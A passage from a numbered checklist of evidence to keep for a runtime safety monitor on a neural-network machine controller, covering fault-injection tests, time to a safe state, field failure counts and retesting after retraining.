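4. The reason for each limit in the monitor, with proofs or boundary tests of the code that applies it.
5. Fault-injection results that include a dead monitor, a disconnected sensor and a late verdict.
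6. The longest measured time from the first wrong output until the machine is safe.
7. The network's outputs and timing with the monitor on and off.
8. Failure counts from operation for each situation, the version of the network that produced them, and a list of situations with too little data.
9. A log of alarms and threshold changes, and a written rule for repeating the tests after retraining.
10. A table that separates the legal requirements the team has met from the voluntary standards and drafts it has chosen to follow.
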